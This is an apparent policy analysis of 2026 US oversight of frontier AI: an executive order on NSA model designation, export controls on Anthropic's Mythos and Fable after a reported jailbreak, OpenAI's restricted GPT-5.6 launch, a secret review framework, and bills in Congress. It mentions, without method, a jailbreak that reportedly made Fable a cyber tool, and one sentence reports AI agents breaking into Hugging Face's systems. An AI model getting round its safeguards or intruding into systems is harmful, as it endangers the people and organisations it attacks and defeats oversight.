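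Under section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause came out of a dispute over the draft. Tillipman recounts that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Some of them feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The version Trump signed 12 days later kept the clause and cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30.

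On paper, the order creates evidence and a label but no binding decision. It lets the same agency, the NSA, help build the test and then apply the threshold, though. The NSA knows more about foreign hackers than a standards agency does, which is a good reason to involve it. It also breaks into foreign networks, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. Only the sharing of models is voluntary. As Tillipman points out, nothing in the order prevents the NSA director from designating a model without a request from its developer.

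About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued testing. No published document explains why publication stopped, and members of Congress began asking about it in August.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners, so it shut off both models for everyone.

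The Commerce Department has long sent such "is informed" letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect immediately and in private, without public comment or a hearing. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

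The government and Anthropic agree that someone found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), but disagree about how much it mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from Sacks. In that account, a trusted partner of both sides showed that the jailbreak could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and Anthropic then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon. According to the privacy association IAPP, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

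Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

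Testers could have settled part of this dispute by giving Fable and GPT-5.5 the same software and counting the serious flaws each found. If the counts were similar, withdrawing Fable would have protected few people, because an attacker could have switched to GPT-5.5. CAISI was well placed to run this comparison, and seems to have tested Fable days before it went offline. But Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. The evidence that influenced them came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and develops its own models. CAISI published no assessment, so outsiders could not tell whether Amazon's finding justified the order.

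On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos, but not from those on Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Public access to Fable returned on 30 June, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), though University of Surrey researchers say the controls ended on 1 July.

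### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but announced that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners. It had shown officials what the models could do before the launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at around 20 companies and reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. If the Axios account is right, officials decided who could use a commercial product rather than just being told.

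No public document shows an order to OpenAI or a legal basis for the request. The company made the formal decision, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the green light for a broad release, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. CAISI again played only a minor role.

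### The August framework and the move towards the White House

Officials presented the voluntary framework to companies on 4 August. Its contents are known only through people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, a developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials carry out the review, and no single office is responsible for it. Developers whose models anyone can download are exempt. This leaves a large gap if an open model has the same hacking abilities as a covered model, because nobody can recall an open model after release.

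The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. Others could not read the framework, although the order had classified only the benchmark. A White House official told Axios that unclassified information was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, and a coalition of left and right was asking the White House to publish it, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

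By then the government had renamed the centre CAISSI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described an informal reporting line. ABC News ran that story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

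Some people quoted in that story feared that the White House would alter or mute findings that the industry disliked, while others thought the move might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. Decision-makers paid little attention when the centre tested a model in June, but staff who work for Kratsios and Cairncross will be harder to overlook. However, because the centre has stopped publishing, nobody outside the government would notice if a finding was changed before it reached decision-makers.

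In the table, "reportedly" marks what rests on unnamed sources or on press accounts of private discussions.

| Step | Who supplied evidence | Who advised | Who decided | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to CAISI's reports, June | Not applicable | Unknown | Administration officials, reportedly | Ordinary control over a government office |
| Controls on Mythos and Fable, 12 June | Amazon, reportedly; CAISI also tested | White House and Treasury officials, reportedly | The Commerce Secretary | Export control law |
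| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI | Government officials, who made the request | OpenAI, formally | None cited |
| Designating a covered model | Classified benchmark | The National Cyber Director and other officials | The NSA director | The President's order, which cites no specific statute |
| Review under the August framework | The developer, which lends the model; several officials review it, reportedly | Unknown | The developer, formally | None, because it is voluntary |
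| CAISSI staff reporting to the White House, autumn | Not applicable | Unknown | The White House and Commerce Department, reportedly | Ordinary control over a government office |

### Why developers comply with a voluntary test

A developer may let the government test its model because it wants the testers' help. It may also hope, as Tillipman suggests, that if a voluntary scheme works, Congress will not pass a mandatory one. Cooperation alone is therefore poor evidence of coercion. But since June, developers have also had reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

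Suppose the review would cost a developer $200 million in delayed sales, and an export order or lost contracts would cost it $2 billion. Before 12 June, the developer might have put the chance that refusing would lead to either outcome at 5%. The expected cost of refusing would have been $100 million, so it would have declined the review. After watching Anthropic lose both models in an afternoon, it might raise its estimate to 20%, making the expected cost $400 million, and accept. The terms of the scheme have not changed, and nobody has threatened the developer.

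This fear is credible because, under export law, the Commerce Secretary can act against a single company within hours, and deliberately breaching a licence requirement is a crime. The government doesn't need to send many letters. Two weeks after the first one, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, although there is no proof that the letter was the reason.

Government contracts could have a similar effect more slowly. An agency that buys AI could require bidders to have taken part in the testing, or give them credit for it. If two bids would otherwise score 88 and 86 out of 100, five points for participating can decide who wins, and the loser will probably take part next time. Prime contractors can also pass the demand down to their suppliers, so it may reach a developer that has never signed a federal contract. Tillipman gives the example of FedRAMP, a security review for cloud services that began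 as guidance, became in practice a condition of selling to the government, and was later written into law.

This is still mostly a forecast for frontier models, but there are signs of it. In March, CAISI agreed to support evaluations for the platform federal agencies use to try out and adopt AI. Few agencies have staff who could test a frontier model themselves, so buyers will welcome any official result. But they could misread it, for example by taking the NSA's designation to mean that a model is safe to buy, when it means that the model is dangerous enough to need special handling.

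The third pressure is fear of retaliation for unrelated disagreements. After the contract dispute early in 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all agencies to stop using its technology. A court had temporarily blocked both measures by June. Other developers could reasonably suspect that the export letter was part of the same dispute, whether or not it was. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls on Anthropic. A published finding that Fable was more dangerous than its rivals would have greatly weakened that suspicion.

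### Whether the order struck the right balance

The administration's security concern is serious. The House Republican Policy Committee summarised it as models that can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. The weeks before such a model's release may be the only time when defenders have it and most attackers don't. Keeping the benchmark classified is also partly justified, because developers could game published questions and attackers could learn from them.

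OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step for American leadership in AI. Both companies sell to the government and expected to help write the framework, so their praise is weak evidence. The order they were judging also let them say no. Within a month, Anthropic had objected to how the government recalled its models, and OpenAI had said a process like the one for GPT-5.6 should not become the long-term default.

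Critics on the left and right describe the result as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system, and that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it. The Center for American Progress made the same case in August, but its main worry was favouritism. Because outsiders cannot see the criteria or the list of trusted partners, it argued, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a competitor of a company he had invested in. The group offered no evidence that this had happened, and accepted that another administration might also have restricted Mythos.

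"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June, when one company needed a licence and another waited for a go-ahead. It is less clear that the term fits the August framework, because no developer is known to have refused a review and outsiders cannot say what would happen if one did. The secrecy is harder to defend than the testing, since the government could publish the threshold, the time limits and the name of the official who decides without revealing the test questions. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that hiding the rules puts smaller companies at a disadvantage, because only the largest have read them.

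### What a developer could challenge in court

The export letter is the most clearly binding of these acts, since it changed what Anthropic could lawfully do. It is still hard to challenge in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the court review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, from which the *Bennett v. Spear* test comes. A company therefore has to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

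There is a good argument that Lutnick exceeded his legal powers. He relied partly on a rule against exports that risk helping military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. He also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Both concern exports, and it isn't clear that letting a foreigner type a question into Fable counts as one. Such a user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't adequately cover it.

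The department has two possible replies. The first is that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The second is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain what someone needs to build a cyber weapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first reply weak, because under the rules it isn't an export to give a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form, even though an engineer can work back to the source code with a lot of work. The second reply could justify controls on particular answers but not on every use of the model. The department's case is much stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights.

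Legion LegalTech, a customer that has staff in Canada and had built its product on Fable, tested some of these arguments before Anthropic did. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). The controls ended about a week later, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Going to court may therefore do little for a company that loses its main product for 18 days, even if the company is legally in the right.

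The other steps are even harder to challenge. The NSA director's designation does not by itself forbid anything, so a court applying *Bennett* would probably find that it had no legal consequences. A clause in the order denies enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue under the order, though it could still rely on other laws. If an agency made participation a condition of a contract, a losing bidder could contest the condition, but Tillipman warns that the judge might review the contract's terms without examining the classified benchmark behind them.

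OpenAI would have had even less basis for a lawsuit, since it agreed to a request. It could have claimed coercion under *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten private companies with legal sanctions to suppress views that the government dislikes. OpenAI would have had to prove that the request contained a threat and that releasing a model is a form of speech. It would also have had to sue the government, one of its customers, while waiting for the government's approval. A request that a company accepts never reaches the courts. Just Security's prediction in June that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system without a basis in statute may be right about a published rule.

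### What Congress could change

Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The table gives the latest reported step for each bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Write the centre into law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million, and order a study of moving it out of NIST | The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June |
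| Great American AI Act | Move the centre out of NIST, authorise $100 million, and have it license private auditors | A discussion draft in June; its sponsors had not introduced it by mid-July |
| FRONTIER Act | Set rules for frontier models | Introduced by August, when one member was pressing for a committee vote in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Deal with government power to restrict models | Introduced by August |
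| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to remote access | Passed the House in January; not yet law at the end of June |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the first bill, which Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes as putting the centre into law. This is the most modest proposal and probably the easiest to pass. A president could no longer abolish the centre by decree, and a secure future might help it recruit staff. But after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably still dismiss its director easily, and no official would have to read its reports. In June the centre already existed, had access to the model and had tested it. Congress would do more good by also requiring the centre to publish its findings by a deadline, with secret details removed.

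The draft Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST and make it a separate body inside the Commerce Department. That would give it more standing, but leave it under the secretary who signed the letter to Anthropic and whose department exists to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of the House committee have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State instead. Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security secrets. The War Department is a large customer for AI and was in court with Anthropic, so companies would have reason to doubt its neutrality.

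The same draft would have the centre license and supervise private auditors. Large developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The centre would therefore have binding authority over auditors but only advisory influence over developers, and the arrangement would bring in more testers than the centre could employ. Developers could still pick lenient auditors unless the centre also made the assignments, as in the clearinghouse proposal. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, a provision most Democrats found too broad (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

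Tillipman suggests dividing the work differently. CAISI would publish the standards, accredited private firms would share the testing, and the NSA would supply the secret details of the threat in a confidential annex. This would keep the NSA's expertise without letting the agency decide in secret which models are covered. The plan would need more money than the centre has, and the administration would have to give up a power it chose only in June.

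The remaining option is an open power to block or restrict a model. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a power, based on outside assessments and with safeguards against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary, with compulsory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override. It sees the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with these questions. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add AI containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

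An open power would give officials more authority than they have now, and they might use it more often. It would also make them state and defend their evidence. In June, for example, the law could have required the Commerce Department to put Amazon's finding in writing, ask CAISI to check it within a week, and restrict only the affected functions of Fable in the meantime. Anthropic would have known what to fix, and a judge would have had a written record to review.

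But a new procedure will achieve little if officials can avoid it. A secretary who finds the open process too slow could send another export letter, which needs no published evidence and takes effect the same day. The Remote Access Security Act would make that easier by removing the best legal objection to such letters. If Congress passes the act, it should require the same disclosure and review for export orders against AI models.
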